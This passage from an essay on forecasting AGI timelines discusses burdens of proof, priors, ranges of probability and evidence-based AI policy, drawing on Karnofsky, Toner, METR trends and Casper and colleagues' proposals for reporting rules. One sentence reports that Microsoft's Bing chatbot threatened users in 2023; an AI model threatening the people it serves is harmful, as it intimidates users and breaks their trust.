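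Aryeh Englander asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if nobody can estimate the risk. Their essay partly answers this by placing the burden of evidence on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for coercion. It could justify a government in not banning a product when the case for a ban rests on a contested forecast of AGI by 2030, but it is no reason to believe that AGI will arrive in 2060. It also doesn't apply to measures that restrict nobody, such as hiring more people to test AI systems.

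### The burden of proof

A common reaction to the idea of transformative AI this century is that it is too wild to believe without very strong arguments. Karnofsky interpreted this as a claim about priors. For instance, most founders who expect their company to become the next Google are wrong, so the same prediction from a new founder starts with a low probability, and it takes evidence to raise it.

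In 2021 Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Moving from Davidson's original figures to these requires evidence with modest likelihood ratios of at least 1.3, about 7 and about 8 respectively. Karnofsky's larger claim, that this could be the most important century in history, needs stronger evidence. He gave that claim a 15% to 30% chance and reckoned that a sceptic might start at about 1 in 1,000. Moving from there to 15% requires a likelihood ratio of about 180.

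Karnofsky also considered the objection that experts have repeatedly overhyped AI. According to the historical review he cites, hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and few experts afterwards expected it soon. He therefore saw little reason to penalise new forecasts heavily. He gave more weight to the objection from steady economic growth, which he said made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier.

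In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described how expectations had changed. Predicting human-level AI before 2050 used to be a bold claim, and one 2016 post used 8,500 words to defend a chance of just over 10% by 2036. Ord's *Broad Timelines* summarises her essay as saying that many firm believers in long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 to 20 years. A commenter doubted that this was true outside technology circles. Two months earlier, a room of computational physicists had laughed when someone asked whether AI might soon replace them.

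Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, put the burden of proof on people with very long timelines. He said he had conservative instincts about evidence and had found Cotra's comparison with the brain too theoretical. He argued that METR's trend and the rapid growth of AI revenue require less theory, and that very long timelines require that growth to slow dramatically. A sceptic replied that a trend proves nothing without an explanation of its cause, giving the example of an accelerating car that, by extrapolation, would eventually exceed the speed of light.

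The sceptic is right that somebody has to explain why a trend will last. But the car example works because we know what will stop the car, and nobody has identified an equally firm limit on AI. The sceptic also doubted METR's methods. Another commenter pointed out that other groups had found doubling times of about four months with different tasks, which answers some of the doubts about METR's choice of tasks. The sceptic replied that reusing METR's methods wouldn't fix flaws in them.

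Courts need a burden of proof because they have to reach a verdict even when the evidence is evenly balanced. A forecaster can instead give a probability, such as 37%, and once she has stated her prior and her likelihood ratios, a burden of proof adds nothing. Arguments about who bears the burden are really arguments about the prior, and would be easier to settle if people stated their priors.

### Ranges of probability

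Even 37% may be too precise. In *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, Violet Hour compares forecasting AGI to joining a poker game without knowing the rules. A newcomer could assign probabilities to her opponents' cards, but she would do better to ask how the game works. Violet Hour would trust long-range forecasts if forecasters are accurate about the near term, we understand why, and the distant future works similarly. Forecasts of wars come close to meeting this standard, but forecasts of AGI do not, so Violet Hour recommends arguing about how AI will develop before arguing about dates.

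One response is to use imprecise probabilities, which replace a single distribution, even a wide one, with a set of distributions. A forecaster who uses them can still say that a coin she knows to be fair has exactly a 50% chance of landing heads. If she knows only that the coin may be bent, she might say that the chance lies between 20% and 80%, and that she has no reason to pick any one number in between.

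The critic who wanted AGI forecasters to report a range of medians had this approach in mind. The critic still thought some dates were less reasonable than others, and was willing to reject a median of 2060 because AI was progressing so fast.

In the strict forecast, Davidson's lowest and highest priors give an 8% and a 55% chance of AGI by 2036, with the rest of the calculation unchanged. Doubt about the factor of 20 would widen the range further. For someone who can't choose between the priors, a range this wide accurately summarizes what the public evidence supports.

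The usual objection is that people still have to act. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on preparations that would save $20 billion if AGI arrived by 2036 and nothing otherwise. The spending is worthwhile if the chance is above 5%, which is true of every probability in the range. If the preparations would save only $4 billion, the chance has to be above 25%, which is true of some probabilities in the range but not others. A government that does nothing then makes the same choice as one that is sure the chance is below 25%. To decide, it needs a further principle, such as preparing for the worst case or settling on a single number.

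The range is still useful because it shows which decisions depend on a guess. Defenders of single numbers answer that people make rough estimates of pros and cons anyway, and that stating the numbers exposes mistakes. A forecaster can satisfy both sides by giving the range and the number she would act on.

### Belief, public claims and policy

Someone's private beliefs, her public claims and a government's policy needn't follow the same rule about which evidence to admit. For her own beliefs, the open rule, which admits private evidence, is best, because by her own estimate she can't expect to gain by ignoring evidence she can use without effort or expense. An insider who has read strong evidence in confidential files would be foolish to plan her career around the strict forecast, which leaves that evidence out.

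In public, she can report both her own 81% and the strict rule's 37%, and explain that the difference comes largely from files she can't publish. The audience for *AI 2027* didn't always get such an explanation. A participant in the forum dispute complained that a 34-minute video about the scenario, made by the charity 80,000 Hours, never mentioned how much the scenario relied on the forecasters' judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, not to stop publishing.

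Policy is harder, because governments have to act before the evidence is complete. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this the "evidence dilemma": acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. According to the report, which over 100 experts helped to produce, AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030. Like any synthesis that waits for published research, the report is somewhat out of date. It relies on evidence published before December 2025, so it leaves out the mathematical results and the METR assessment of 2026.

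The Finnish critic thought an earlier version of this passage encouraged governments to act without proper evidence. The critic's opponent pointed out that the passage referred to limited evidence, not a complete lack of it. The critic supported preparing for emergencies of any kind, a long-standing policy in Finland, and objected mainly to drastic measures aimed at AI.

American politicians had a similar argument in 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and called for rules based on empirical evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) answered in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that setting the standard of evidence too high can prevent that evidence from appearing. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what companies may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is a substantive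 rule, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Scientific uncertainty can justify delaying the ban, but it is a reason to require the labels sooner.

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures for gathering evidence about AI, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and reports on computing power. Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for these measures. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company never published an account of what had gone wrong. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers, because opponents could use the documents in court. As of February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues examined fully required independent risk assessments.

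Many people who call for evidence-based policy could accept reporting rules. Casper and colleagues criticise one group of seventeen researchers for vagueness, but that group asked for a high standard of evidence only if a policy is "highly committal", and most reporting rules aren't. Companies may fear that the reports will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to allow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also asks governments to set up reporting by leading developers to give researchers evidence.

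The worked forecast shows why disclosure could matter more than further argument. Suppose an official would support a costly restriction only if she put the chance of AGI by 2036 above 70%. Given METR's public conclusion, her estimate is 62%, so she does not support it. On the assumptions behind the table, there is about a 40% chance that the files contain strong evidence, which would raise her estimate to 81%, and a 60% chance that they contain moderate evidence, which would lower it to 50%. She might change her decision if she could see the files or if an evaluator told her how strong the evidence was.

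Some people prefer policies that don't depend on when AGI arrives. In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of the protest group PauseAI US argues that most new forecasts don't matter to someone with a strong plan, and that a plan is too fragile if every small update changes it. That is sensible advice about small updates, but her plan is an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, which would mean giving up much more if AGI were fifty years away than if it were five.

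Reporting rules are cheaper, but they take time. If a government needs two years to pass a law and companies need another year to produce their first reports, officials will have no new evidence until the end of 2029. Under the public rule, there is about a 27% chance that AGI will have arrived by then.
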